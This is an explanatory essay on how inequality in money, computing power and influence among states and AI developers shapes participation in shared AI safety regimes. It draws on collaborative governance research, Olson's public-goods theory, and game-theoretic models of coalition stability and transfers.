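# Unequal power and resources, and who joins shared AI safety regimes

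## Shared AI safety regimes, and how unequal their possible members are

A shared AI safety regime is a set of rules, commitments or procedures on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) that several states, several AI developers, or both can join. Some are legally binding, while others rely on promises. Governments and companies have set up many of them since 2023, including summit declarations, codes of conduct, a network of government testing institutes and a treaty. An AI developer here is a company or laboratory that trains general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants.

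The parties that might join a shared AI safety regime are very unequal. Four American technology companies each planned to spend more than $130 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, and the most advanced models come from the United States and China. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a group of national leaders asked that countries in all regions get access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted testing, which suggests that many lack it now.

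A shared AI safety regime can fail in two opposite ways, because weak parties may lack the money, staff or knowledge to join, while strong parties may have no need to. Training and funds might bring in a poor state, but they will not persuade a company that already does well alone. Such a company may join only if the terms change or if staying out becomes a disadvantage. If a large developer stays out and skips precautions, its rivals inside the regime are at a disadvantage and have a reason to cut their own precautions. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned in September 2026 against such a "race to the bottom on AI safety", as reported in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

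No study appears to have tested statistically whether unequal power and resources affect who joins shared AI safety regimes. The evidence consists of texts, attendance and lists of signatures. These show what a party did, but its reasons usually have to be inferred.

### Regimes and the three steps of taking part

Scholars of international relations often work with the narrower concept of multilateralism. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses John Ruggie's classic definition, in which three or more states coordinate their relations according to general principles of conduct. Natorski finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant collaborations on AI. Companies and civil society groups also participate in many of them, but states keep the decisive say over the agenda, negotiation and implementation.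 The study covers developments up to mid-2025. The wider sense of "regime" used here also includes arrangements that only companies can join, and texts that company heads and heads of government sign together.

Participation has three steps: attending, signing and carrying out. A party can take one without the next.

Britain and Japan are a recent case of attending without signing, if only briefly. On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a remote meeting that produced the text published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The British and Japanese prime ministers took part, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), but neither country was on the list of signatories in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published the same day. Both were on the list in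 Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) a day later. The delay may have been clerical, since the Canadian list was marked as still being updated, but it shows why a count of signatories needs a date.

Arms control so far offers a clearer example than AI of a party signing an agreement without carrying it out. North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and later declared that it was leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate. On that view, North Korea is still a party to the treaty even though it has nuclear weapons. It is too early to tell whether signatories of the Paris Call will keep their promises. These include a public repository of test results, among other things, but Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions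 in the French announcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth.

A party can also carry out a regime's measures without signing anything. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues observe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons and benefit everyone else in the process. The fact that a party hasn't signed is therefore weak evidence that it does nothing about safety.

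### Power, resources and the outside option

A party's resources are the money, staff, expertise and computing power it can use to take part in a regime or to do without it. Power is the ability to get one's way, whether by acting alone, blocking others or setting the terms. The two often go together, but not always. In a body that decides by consensus, a small state can hold up a text with a single diplomat. A company with a hundred billion dollars to invest still has to obey the laws of the countries where it operates. A state can also have blocking power because it is too important to leave out. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that no broad consensus on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree.

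A party's outside option is what it can get by staying out of a regime or leaving it. Let B be the benefit of membership, C the burden of membership and W the outside option. A purely self-interested party will want to join when B − C is greater than W, but it must also be able to bear C.

In an invented example, membership gives a small state and a leading developer the same benefit of 10 at the same cost of 4, so each nets 6 by joining. Outside, the state gets 1 and the developer gets 8. The state wants to join, but it may not have 4 to spend. The developer can easily afford the 4 but stays out because it does better outside. Someone looking only at the list of members couldn't tell that the two are absent for different reasons.

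Treaty drafters know that a state's alternatives to membership change over time. Finke found that earlier agreements on arms and the environment had no particular criteria for ending the whole treaty and mainly regulated how a single state could leave. A right to withdraw can make joining more attractive, because a government's view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Finke imagines a treaty that limits the computing power used to train a model, and an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to train at the limit. Members would want time to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre built so far took around four months, so Finke recommends that a departing member give four months' notice.

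This is a thought experiment that depends heavily on the assumption that no member can switch off another's computers. Under that assumption, a great power stays in the regime mainly because breaking its word would damage its reputation.

### Which parts of AI safety everyone can share

The outside option also depends on what the regime produces. A public good, such as light from a street lamp, is a benefit that nobody can withhold from anyone else and that one person's use does not reduce. A common-pool resource, such as a lake that a whole village fishes, is also hard to keep people from using, but each user depletes it. Free riding means enjoying what others provide without contributing, as when a resident who refused to contribute to the street lamp walks home under it.

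Blomquist and colleagues treat AI safety as a global public good, like a stable climate. If developers avoid a catastrophic accident, countries that contributed nothing to avoiding it benefit too. Much safety knowledge is also a public good once published, because one laboratory can use a testing method without preventing another from using it. A company that pays for precautions bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, so markets are likely to supply too little safety. This argument is theoretical, and they do not measure the shortfall.

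The inputs, however, are ordinary private goods. Computing power, research funds and specialist staff are scarce, and whoever controls them can keep others from using them. An evaluator who spends a month on one model cannot spend that month on another.

Common-pool resources are harder to find in this field. Public trust in AI perhaps comes closest, since every developer relies on it and a serious accident at one company could deplete it for the rest. The comparison is loose, however, because good conduct can rebuild trust and ordinary use need not reduce it.

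Club goods fall between public and private goods because members can share them without using them up but can withhold them from outsiders. The Paris Call's signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their tests, which are a public good because anyone will be able to read them. They also spoke of sharing timely information on serious incidents between companies and governments, which would be a club good if they kept it to themselves. Because published findings benefit outsiders too, they make staying out more attractive, whereas confidential warnings that only members receive are a reason to join.

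Some safety work also makes models more capable, or requires a capable model. Blomquist and colleagues note that a country may therefore keep safety tools private to protect its technological advantage, even when sharing them would make everyone safer.

### How large the inequality is

Money is the easiest resource to count. At the end of October 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up the figures four companies had given investors for their capital spending that year.

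| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

In January the total was a little over $640 billion. Fitzgerald's source is a personal blog, but press reports give much the same sum. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, citing the New York Times, puts it at more than $720 billion, roughly three times the level two years earlier, with most of it going to AI. SpaceX planned to spend another $88.1 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

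These figures cover warehouses and offices as well as AI, and they do not measure spending on safety. They also do not rank AI developers, because a developer may use machines it does not own. Amazon rents computing power to developers, and Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI. Nor does high spending mean that a company has spare cash. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Finance.ua. A company in that position may be reluctant to accept a rule that delays its revenue, even if it has a great deal of computing power.

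The gap between countries is also wide. Kerry and colleagues cite an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, that puts total AI investment at $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. These figures date from early 2025, so they exclude spending in 2026. Africa's share is barely visible in Kerry and colleagues' chart of venture capital.

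Even fewer countries can build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. According to Kerry and colleagues, only a small number of nations and large technology companies had the money and data to develop such models up to the end of 2024. Finke ranks the United States first and China second, with American models around seven months ahead, based on an estimate by Emberson (2026).

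The seven-month lag between the two countries' models is small next to the eightfold difference in investment, so investment is a poor guide to how far apart the models are. Seven months is also short for diplomacy. The leader could lose its advantage while a treaty was still being negotiated, and the follower might hope to catch up, so both have reason to ask what the other will do before they accept a limit. The lag hardly matters to a country with no frontier developer, because it gives up little by accepting limits. Its difficulty is finding the people and machines to check what others have built.

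### The regimes compared

The table below lists the main regimes whose membership later sections examine. Most are non-binding. The Call for Control, for instance, does not create a UN agency or require testing, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

| Regime | Date | Who may join | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Companies that develop frontier models | No; an industry body |
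| Hiroshima Process code of conduct, from the G7 | 2023 | AI developers | No |
| Declarations of the summits on responsible military AI (REAIM) | From 2023 | States | No |
| Declarations of the AI summits, starting at Bletchley Park | From 2023 | States at the summit | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 2024 | AI developers | No |
| Council of Europe framework convention on AI | 2024 | Member states and certain others | Yes, for those that ratify it |
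| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | 2024 | Government AI institutes and similar bodies | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models | No, but the EU AI Act behind it does |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | National and EU leaders | No |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security | November 2026 | States, companies and civil society groups | No |

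Regimes differ as much in who may join as in legal force. The leaders behind the Call for Control want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, but companies cannot sign it, so a developer's absence from the signatories is no evidence of its attitude. Kerry and colleagues favour many overlapping bodies over a single central one, because the others can carry on if one fails. Having several regimes may also affect participation, since a party can choose the one that requires least of it.

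Three lines of research lead to different expectations about who will join. In the study of collaborative governance, where public agencies and outside parties try to reach consensus, one view is that unequal power and resources keep parties away. In the theory of public goods, one view is that a dominant party helps, because it may gain enough from the result to pay for much of it alone. Research on commons such as fisheries and irrigation systems supports a third view, that a regime's rules and its members' outside options matter more than inequality itself.

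## The view that imbalance keeps parties away

Much of the research on collaborative governance concerns local problems, such as how to manage a river or how to protect an endangered animal on land that people want to use. One widely used framework comes from two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Ansell and Gash (2008), in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice*, set six conditions for calling a forum collaborative governance:

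- a public agency or institution starts it;
- people or groups from outside government take part;
- they help to make the decisions, rather than only giving advice;
- the forum has a formal organisation and meets as a group;
- it aims for consensus, even if it does not reach it;
- it deals with public policy or public management.

Few of the AI regimes listed earlier meet all six, since most are open only to companies or only to states. The framework therefore applies to them by analogy.

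### How Ansell and Gash built their model

Ansell and Gash collected 137 cases, most of them studies of a single attempt to collaborate in one sector. They planned to code the cases and analyse them statistically, but dropped the plan because researchers described similar things in different words and much of the information was missing.

Instead they used a method they call successive approximation. They built a model from 32 studies, including many of the prominent theoretical works, then checked and revised it against random batches of 30, 33 and 42 more. By the end they disagreed about how to represent the main relationships, and they used the last batch to settle this.

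This method can show that a problem recurs in many settings, but not how much a given imbalance lowers the chance that a party joins. Ansell and Gash used each batch both to test the model and to improve it, so the final version was never tested independently. Most of the studies assessed whether the parties negotiated in good faith, reached consensus or were satisfied with the process, and very few measured what the forums achieved. The search covered only publications in English, which gave American cases too much weight, and disputes over natural resources make up a large share of the cases. Ansell and Gash present the model as a hypothesis for others to test.

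The model's three starting conditions are the parties' history of conflict or cooperation, their incentives to take part, and the differences in their power, resources and knowledge. A history of bitter conflict makes success unlikely unless the parties depend heavily on each other or somebody takes steps to rebuild trust. But in some disputes over land and water, deadlock hurt both sides so much that they agreed to talk. The other two conditions are more relevant to how inequality affects who joins.

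### Why weak parties stay away

Some parties cannot take part properly even if they want to. People who share an interest may have no organisation to represent them, especially when they are scattered and the problem is long-term. Others lack the expertise to discuss a technical question, or the time to attend months of meetings.

Other weak parties could attend but expect stronger ones to manipulate the process. Ansell and Gash cite Bradford's study of Ontario, where the provincial government tried to make policy on job training and workplace safety through collaboration. Firms' informal access to senior officials undermined the attempt. American environmental groups are often sceptical of collaborative forums because they believe these favour industry. One critic, Echeverria, made this complaint about planning for the Platte River, arguing that development interests are easier to organise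 than the large, scattered public that conservation groups speak for. Other participants may have seen the process differently.

Training and travel money may help bring in a weak party that lacks capacity, but they do little for one that thinks the outcome has already been decided elsewhere. That party needs evidence that its participation will affect the outcome. Ansell and Gash found that incentives to take part fall when people see their contribution as merely advisory or ceremonial.

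Imbalance can also weaken commitment without reducing attendance. A party that distrusts a forum may still attend to keep the others from ignoring its interests, or because the law requires it to. Attendance records would then understate the problem, which may appear only when the parties have to carry out what they agreed.

Their first proposition, which addresses these problems, is that if an imbalance is so great that important parties cannot participate meaningfully, effective collaboration requires a deliberate effort to empower and represent the weaker ones. The proposition concerns whether collaboration works, which is a broader question than who joins. It also allows for unequal parties to collaborate without special measures, as long as the weaker ones can participate meaningfully.

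### Why strong parties stay away

A strong party may have better ways to get what it wants than joining a shared regime. It may be able to act alone, or it may have allies in a court or legislature. Researchers call the search for the most favourable forum "venue shopping". It can continue after a party joins, since a member that dislikes how discussions are going can still take its case elsewhere. Even if that member stays, the possibility that it will leave gives the others less reason to commit themselves.

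Two of the propositions follow from this. The first is that if parties can pursue their goals alone or in another venue, collaboration will work only if they believe they depend heavily on one another. The second is that if they depend on one another only because the matter can be settled nowhere but in the forum, its sponsors must persuade courts, legislators and executives in advance to respect its decisions.

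Power in one venue does not always carry over to another. Ansell and Gash cite Barbara Gray's 1989 book *Collaborating*, in which she observed that environmentalists preferred congressional hearings because they believed they had the upper hand there. In a collaborative forum, these groups feared industry's influence. A single ranking of parties by power would not predict which will join, because each party compares its position in the forum with its position elsewhere.

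Gray also argued that timing matters. A party that believes its power is rising will be reluctant to bind itself, because it expects better terms later. Suppose the invented developer from the previous section, which nets 6 a year by joining, can get 5 outside the regime this year but expects 8 next year. If membership binds it for both years, joining brings 12 and staying out brings 13, so it stays out even though joining is better this year. If it can leave after a year, it can get 6 inside and then 8 outside, for a total of 14, so it joins. The right to leave therefore gets the developer to join, but only until it becomes more powerful.

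The same reasoning implies that a party in decline should be eager to settle the terms early. Each party acts on its own forecast, though, which may be wrong. Two rivals may each expect to be ahead next year, and then both will want to wait.

Mutual dependence can matter more to collaboration than power or goodwill. Ansell and Gash found that fierce opponents sometimes collaborate successfully because neither can achieve its goals without the other. Parties that trust each other and share the same values may still fail to collaborate if each finds it easier to act alone. If this is right, inequality keeps strong parties away mainly when it means they don't need the others.

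### The shadow of the state

Governments can make staying out less attractive through the "shadow of the state", the threat that regulators or courts will impose something worse if the parties do not agree among themselves. A party may then join even though the forum itself offers no more than before. In disputes over endangered species, for example, all sides commonly prefer collaboration to a long and expensive court case.

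Closing off a legal challenge can help collaboration, as a dispute over a tortoise in Nevada shows. A court refused to invalidate the tortoise's emergency listing as an endangered species, so opponents could no longer hope to remove the listing that way, and successful collaboration followed. Ansell and Gash take the case from a 2001 study by Reilly, who also described a "balance of terror" that kept rivals participating because each feared losing out if it was absent.

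The order of events in Nevada fits the argument, but a single case cannot show that the parties would have stayed away from negotiations if the court had ruled differently. The court also both closed an alternative venue and left a strict rule in force, and either could have led the parties to negotiate.

Ansell and Gash warn that an order to collaborate can hide a lack of real commitment, and they propose that even a compulsory forum needs the parties' support. Pressure to collaborate also depends on an authority that can impose a worse result. AI developers face such authorities, but states have no government above them. A state that wants to put similar pressure on another has to use its own means, such as trade restrictions.

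### Whether sharing power solves the problem

If imbalance keeps parties away, the obvious remedy is to share power more evenly, and leadership is one way to do this. Ansell and Gash propose that where trust is low but power is fairly equal and the parties have a reason to take part, a neutral outsider such as a professional mediator may be enough. Where power or incentives are very uneven, success is more likely if one of the parties provides a leader whom all of them already respect. Such leaders are not always available, and one who helps the weaker side may no longer seem neutral to the stronger side.

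It is not always obvious which side is weaker, because power has several sources. Hafer, Ran and Hossain (2022), in *Rethinking Perspectives of Power in Collaborative Governance*, describe a framework by Purdy (2012) that distinguishes three of them:

- **Authority**, such as a regulator's right to take the final decision.
- **Resources**, such as a company's money, information and expert staff.
- **Discursive legitimacy**, which is a party's standing to speak on an issue. A patients' group may have it even if it has little money.

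Parties can use each source of power to influence who participates, how the process works and what it covers. So a party with few resources may still have leverage if the forum would lack credibility without it. Purdy acknowledged that such a fixed assessment misses how power shifts as the parties deal with one another.

Sharing power can also fail. Ran and Qi, in *Is power sharing the solution to power asymmetry in collaborative governance?*, identify six conditions that affect whether it makes collaboration more effective. They expect it to help less in these situations:

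- The wider institutional environment does little to encourage collaboration.
- The task is urgent, so the parties have no time to negotiate who decides.
- A higher authority has ordered them to work together.
- They have little experience of sharing power. The strong may be reluctant to give it up, and the weak may not be able to use it.
- A few parties hold the sources of power and cannot easily pass them on.
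- The parties do not find the balance of costs and benefits acceptable.

Frontier AI arguably has at least two of these features, because a few companies and countries hold most of the computing power and many governments consider the matter urgent. Delegations with an equal say over a summit text can still differ in their means to test a model.

The last condition also allows an exception to the view that imbalance keeps parties away, since participants may tolerate an unequal arrangement if they expect its benefits to outweigh what they give up. Ran and Qi nevertheless advise caution about joining partners whose sources of power are extremely unequal. In *Contingencies of Power Sharing in Collaborative Governance* (2018), the article behind their summary, they recommend designing each arrangement for its circumstances instead of always trying to balance power. Their six statements are propositions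 and do not measure how often parties join.

Hafer and colleagues go further and question whether imbalance is necessarily a problem. They reviewed 51 articles from leading public administration journals and classified 24 as treating power mainly as a resource that parties hold, and 17 as concerned mainly with domination and how to correct it. They think relying heavily on these two approaches has led researchers to assume that imbalance is harmful.

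They give two kinds of counterexample. Temporary central control can speed up the response to an emergency such as a fire or flood. A charity may also work successfully with a clearly more powerful company, provided the charity can still carry out its mission. They add that a manager who tries to balance power is also using power, and may harm the position of other participants.

They include Ansell and Gash among the researchers who treat imbalance as a problem to correct. That is a fair criticism of Ansell and Gash's general tone, but their first proposition applies only when imbalance prevents important parties from participating meaningfully. The charity in the example can participate meaningfully, so it does not contradict the proposition, though it does count against the simpler claim that any large gap in power will keep the weaker party away.

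### A test of what makes forums inclusive

Ansell, Doberstein and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding inclusion in collaborative governance*, examined more systematically why some forums include most of the relevant parties and others do not. They used 39 cases from a databank whose contributing researchers had answered a standard set of questions. The cases came from countries including Australia, Canada, Germany, the United States and Vietnam, and covered subjects from health to drug trafficking.

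They used qualitative comparative analysis, which finds combinations of conditions that occur together with an outcome in a fairly small number of cases. They treated a condition as present if the researcher had scored it 4 or 5 out of 5, and as absent otherwise. They counted a forum as inclusive if it scored 4 or 5 on a question about how many of the relevant and affected parties it included. They excluded 18 cases with missing answers, which left 21.

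Three combinations covered all of the inclusive cases. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers.

| Combination of conditions | Inclusive cases |
|---|---|
| Regular face-to-face meetings, work on aligning interests, joint problem-solving and a purpose that favours wide participation | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Work on aligning interests and joint problem-solving, without initial trust or a purpose that favours wide participation | 4 of 13 (31%) |
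| Initial trust and a purpose that favours wide participation, without much work on aligning interests or joint problem-solving | 2 of 13 (15%) |

Ansell and colleagues did not rely on the third combination because it covered few cases. The second is more interesting because it suggests that a forum can include most parties without trust at the start. They then looked at what accompanied the work on aligning interests and found that mutual dependence was one factor. Where it was missing, a leader good at bringing parties together, along with joint fact-finding, appeared to take its place.

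These numbers are small, and the direction of cause is uncertain. Joint problem-solving may attract parties, but problems may also be easier to solve in a forum that already includes nearly everyone. The study supports the idea that dependence and leadership bring parties in. More importantly, it did not test inequality of power or resources, so it leaves open whether imbalance keeps parties away.

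Ansell and colleagues also read the case descriptions. Participation stayed stable in 17 cases, rose in 9 and fell in 8, and they set the other 5 aside. When participation fell or a forum closed, the cause was very often a change of government, policy or funding. Participants also left when they thought they could gain more by acting independently, which fits the argument about strong parties.

In the Blackfoot Challenge, an American land management project, a rancher and an environmental regulator began with little trust but could not achieve their goals without each other. The forum grew to include more than 20 people over a decade. In an American partnership on fish and shellfish farming, participation declined even though members felt dependent on one another and had reasons to take part. The case study attributed the decline to unbalanced representation and high turnover among public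 officials.

Some parties are absent because nobody invited them. When the Australian state of Victoria set up a committee on family violence, the government kept it workable by including only the main umbrella organisations among the non-governmental groups. The other groups were not absent because they were weak or had better alternatives to joining. A state may likewise be absent from an AI summit because the host did not invite it.

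### Cooperation between local governments

Local governments offer another comparison, because towns of very different size and wealth often have to decide whether to provide a service together. *The Institutional Collective Action Framework* (Feiock, 2013) starts from the fact that authority is divided, so one government's decisions affect others. For example, if a town upstream lets its sewage works decay, the town downstream suffers.

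Cooperation could solve such problems, but it has costs of its own. In a paper on agreements within metropolitan areas, Feiock names four:

- **Information costs**: finding out what each government wants and could gain.
- **Negotiation costs**: agreeing on how to divide the gains and the bill.
- **Enforcement costs**: making sure that each government does what it promised.
- **Agency costs**: the losses that arise when the officials who negotiate do not act as their residents would wish.

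These costs depend on the service, the communities, their political institutions and the networks between them. Feiock expects governments to favour the form of cooperation that brings the greatest gain for the least cost, given the risk that it will fail. Two towns that share a road may need only an informal understanding, but they may need a binding contract if they own a plant jointly.

Inequality could affect several of these costs at once. A rich town and a poor one may disagree more about how to divide the bill, and the poor one may find it harder to check whether the other has kept its word. But inequality could also increase the gains if one town has spare capacity that the other needs. The framework therefore does not imply that unequal governments will always cooperate less.

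The best available summary of the evidence is *Factors explaining inter-municipal cooperation in service delivery* (Bel i Queralt and Warner, 2016), a meta-regression, or statistical analysis of the results of earlier studies. It found strong evidence that budget pressure encourages municipalities to cooperate. Geography and how governments are organised also mattered. Earlier studies had conflicting results on the effect of a community's wealth and on economies of scale, a common argument for cooperation among small municipalities. The meta-regression could not explain either conflict.

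The finding on budget pressure conflicts with the expectation that parties with few resources will stay away, probably because municipalities often cooperate to save money. A town that shares a waste collection service may spend less than it would alone, whereas an environmental group that joins a planning forum has to find extra staff and time. Scarcity may therefore encourage a party to join when membership replaces something it would have to pay for anyway. In AI, a shared testing facility might attract a poorly funded institute, while a new duty to write reports might deter it.

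Evidence about wealth would be more relevant, but Bel i Queralt and Warner call for more studies before anyone draws a conclusion. Their subject is also narrower than AI safety. Municipalities usually share a legal system and a national government, so courts and ministries can enforce agreements between them.

### Forums that never formed

Many studies of cooperation begin with an agreement or forum that already exists. *Regional Governance and Institutional Collective Action for Environmental Sustainability* (2017), for example, examined 564 environmental agreements between local authorities in four urban regions of China to find out why some were informal, others formal and others imposed from above. Such data can help explain which kind of agreement cities choose, but they do not cover cities that considered cooperating and decided against it.

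The 137 cases that Ansell and Gash collected have a similar gap. Most describe an attempt to set up a collaborative forum. Some of these forums failed or lost members, but researchers would rarely study one that never held a first meeting. If extreme inequality stops forums from forming, the collection will contain few examples of it and will understate its effect. The collection could also overstate the effect, because researchers who study a failed forum may blame its most visible inequality even if equally unequal forums succeeded without anyone writing about them.

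Ansell and Gash suggest improving the evidence by comparing many independent forums under the same programme or law, such as the American National Estuary Program. To explain who joins, a researcher would also need a list of everyone who could have taken part, including those who stayed out. Such a list is easy to draw up for AI regimes open to all states, but harder for developers, because someone must first decide how large or advanced a company has to be for its absence to be meaningful.

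## The view that a dominant party makes a regime easier to form

Inequality can also help. The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group is more likely to get what it needs if one member is much larger than the others, because a member that gains enough from a public good will supply it even if it has to pay the whole cost. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson (2002) call this the "Olson effect" in *Unequal Irrigators*.

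### When one party pays for everyone

Suppose a shared good costs 100 and three parties would each gain 80 from it. Together they would gain 240, but none will pay for it alone, because that would mean losing 20. They would have to share the cost, and each has a reason to hold back in case the other two pay. If the gains are 150, 60 and 30 instead, the total is the same, but the largest party will pay the full 100 and still be 50 better off. The other two gain 60 and 30 without paying.

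The Olson effect is therefore a prediction about whether a group gets the good, not about who joins a regime. In the example, the dominant party acts alone, and the other two have little reason to sign anything that would oblige them to contribute.

Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson illustrate the effect with Pul Eliya, a village in what was then Ceylon, where landowners had a duty to clean the irrigation canal. If each farmer cleans the stretch that crosses his own land, a large landowner has more canal to clean but also more crops to water, so he may clean his stretch even if nobody else does. The argument is weaker where the length of canal on a farm is only weakly related to the farm's size.

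A dominant party can also help with start-up costs. A dam brings no benefit until it is finished, and a rich farmer may be the only one who can raise the money to build it. Local elites helped establish irrigation systems in India, China and Japan, partly because they could give orders as well as pay. The first institute able to test frontier models may have needed a rich sponsor for similar reasons.

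However, a dominant party will often supply too little. If the good in the example is a safety test, a more thorough version might cost another 100 and add half as much benefit as the basic one provides, or 75, 30 and 15 for the respective parties. The group would gain from the better test, since the total added benefit of 120 is more than the added cost of 100. But the largest party would pay 100 to get 75, so it stops at the basic version.

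Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied this reasoning to military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). If an alliance deters an attack, all its members are safer, so small members can rely on large ones. They found that NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence in 1964. This fits the theory, although the United States also had military commitments outside NATO. These countries had all signed the treaty, so inequality affected how much they contributed, not whether they were members.

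A later model by Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan suggests that a moderately unequal group may conserve a resource less than either an equal group or a very unequal one. In the model, people who own too little of the resource will not conserve it whatever the others do, so some inequality reduces conservation by pushing people below that threshold. Extreme inequality can increase conservation again by creating a dominant owner. Most of the field studies that Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson review report that inequality is harmful.

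### Testing and restraint

Whether a dominant party is enough depends on how the parties' efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett explains the difference in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). With a best-shot good, only the largest single effort counts, so one country with suitable rockets could deflect an asteroid on behalf of the whole world. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link good, where everyone's benefit depends on the party that does least, because the disease could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it.

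AI safety includes both kinds. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as intended) would be a best-shot good. They treat basic safety capabilities and monitoring as a weakest-link good, because unsafe development in one country can endanger all the others. A single rich laboratory could develop and publish a test for dangerous biological knowledge, but it could not make a limit on training work by itself, since one developer that ignored the limit could create the danger the others had avoided.

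Blomquist and colleagues also warn that a great power may achieve less with its own safety standards if it does not coordinate with its rivals, because acting separately can intensify the race between them.

The earlier example gives a different result if the good is restraint that works only when all three parties join. The table shows the results if each party loses 40 by restraining itself, and if the largest party instead loses 200 because it has the most to give up.

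| | Largest party | Middle party | Smallest party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 150 | 60 | 30 | 240 |
| Net gain if restraint costs each party 40 | 110 | 20 | −10 | 120 |
| Net gain if it costs the largest party 200 and the others 40 | −50 | 20 | −10 | −40 |

At a cost of 40 each, the smallest party would lose 10 by joining, so it stays out and the regime fails for everyone. A transfer of slightly more than 10 from the largest party, which can easily afford it, would make joining worthwhile. If the benefits had been equal, at 80 each, all three would have gained 40 and joined without any payment, so the obstacle here comes from inequality.

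If restraint costs the largest party 200, its costs exceed its benefits by 50. The middle party gains 20, but half of that must cover the smallest party's loss. That leaves only 10 to offer the largest party, so no transfer among the three can bring it in. When a regime needs everyone, transfers can make all of them better off only if total benefits exceed total costs. In this example, restraint must cost the largest party less than 160. Other countries that would benefit could also contribute, which would raise the limit.

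Inequality therefore makes a regime easier to form when the strong party gains the most from it, but harder when that party has to give up the most. A country with leading AI developers could be in both positions. It may be the most willing to pay for testing, because it has the experts and wants to know what its models can do, but the least willing to accept a limit on training.

*Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) contains a more general version of this result. In the model, each country has a level of effort it would choose for everyone. The least interested country sets the actual level, because any extra effort by the others would be wasted. An agreement can raise the level only if that country joins, but joining without a transfer would leave it worse off, so no agreement that improves the outcome is stable. With well-designed transfers,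 at least one such agreement is always stable.

The pattern of inequality also matters. Agreement is easier when a few countries have a very strong interest in the good and the rest are only slightly less interested than the agreement requires. It is harder when one country is far more reluctant than the others, because they have to pay it a lot. Caparrós and Finus call reluctant countries "weak" because their interest in the good is weak, whatever their wealth. In an agreement on AI, the most reluctant country might also have the most computing power, and the other members would then have to compensate a country richer than themselves.

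### When a voluntary agreement is stable

Many public goods depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. Economists have studied this case mainly for greenhouse gas emissions. No court can force a sovereign state to stay in a climate agreement, so they ask whether states would choose to stay.

The usual test comes from a 1983 study of price cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues, as Colmer (2011) explains in *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Let S be the set of members and let π stand for what a country gets. The two conditions are:

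- for every member i, π(i) when S is the membership is at least as high as π(i) when i has left and the others remain;
- for every outsider j, π(j) when S is the membership is at least as high as π(j) when j has joined.

A small calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose every country gains 1 from each unit of effort that any country makes, and a country that makes an effort of q loses q²/2, so each additional unit adds a larger loss than the last. A country acting alone stops at an effort of 1, because any further effort would add more to its losses than to its gains. Members of an agreement take each other's gains into account, so if there are m members, each makes an effort of m.

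A member that leaves an agreement of m countries cuts its effort from m to 1, which saves it (m² − 1)/2. The remaining members each cut their effort from m to m − 1 because they have one country fewer to consider. Total effort falls by 2(m − 1), and the country that left loses that much benefit. In an agreement of three, leaving saves 4 and loses 4, so a member gains nothing by leaving. In an agreement of four, leaving saves 7.5 and loses only 6.

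The largest stable agreement therefore has three members, however many countries there are. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) derives the same limit for equal countries. With seven equal countries, an agreement of three achieves 24% of the gain from full cooperation.

In 1994, Barrett had reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion, which he called the "paradox of cooperation". Stable agreements either have few members or achieve little more than the countries would have achieved separately. This result concerns equal countries.

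### What transfers change

Colmer considered seven countries whose costs became less and less equal while the average stayed the same. The percentages below show how much of the gain from full cooperation the best stable agreement achieved.

| Countries' cost levels (average 100) | Without transfers | With transfers |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 24% | 24% |
| From 97 to 103 | 9% | 24% |
| From 70 to 130 | 7% | 29% |
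| From 10 to 190 | 2% | 46% |

Without transfers, even a slight difference in costs reduced the largest stable agreement from three members to two. As inequality increased, the only stable agreement was between the two countries with the highest costs, which contributed least. The countries that could have done most stayed out because the others would have left much of the work to them.

With transfers, the largest agreement still had only three members, but it could include countries with low costs. The three countries with the lowest costs would together achieve the 46% in the last row. That is about 23 times as much as the agreement with one fewer member achieved, so the number of members is a poor guide to what a regime accomplishes.

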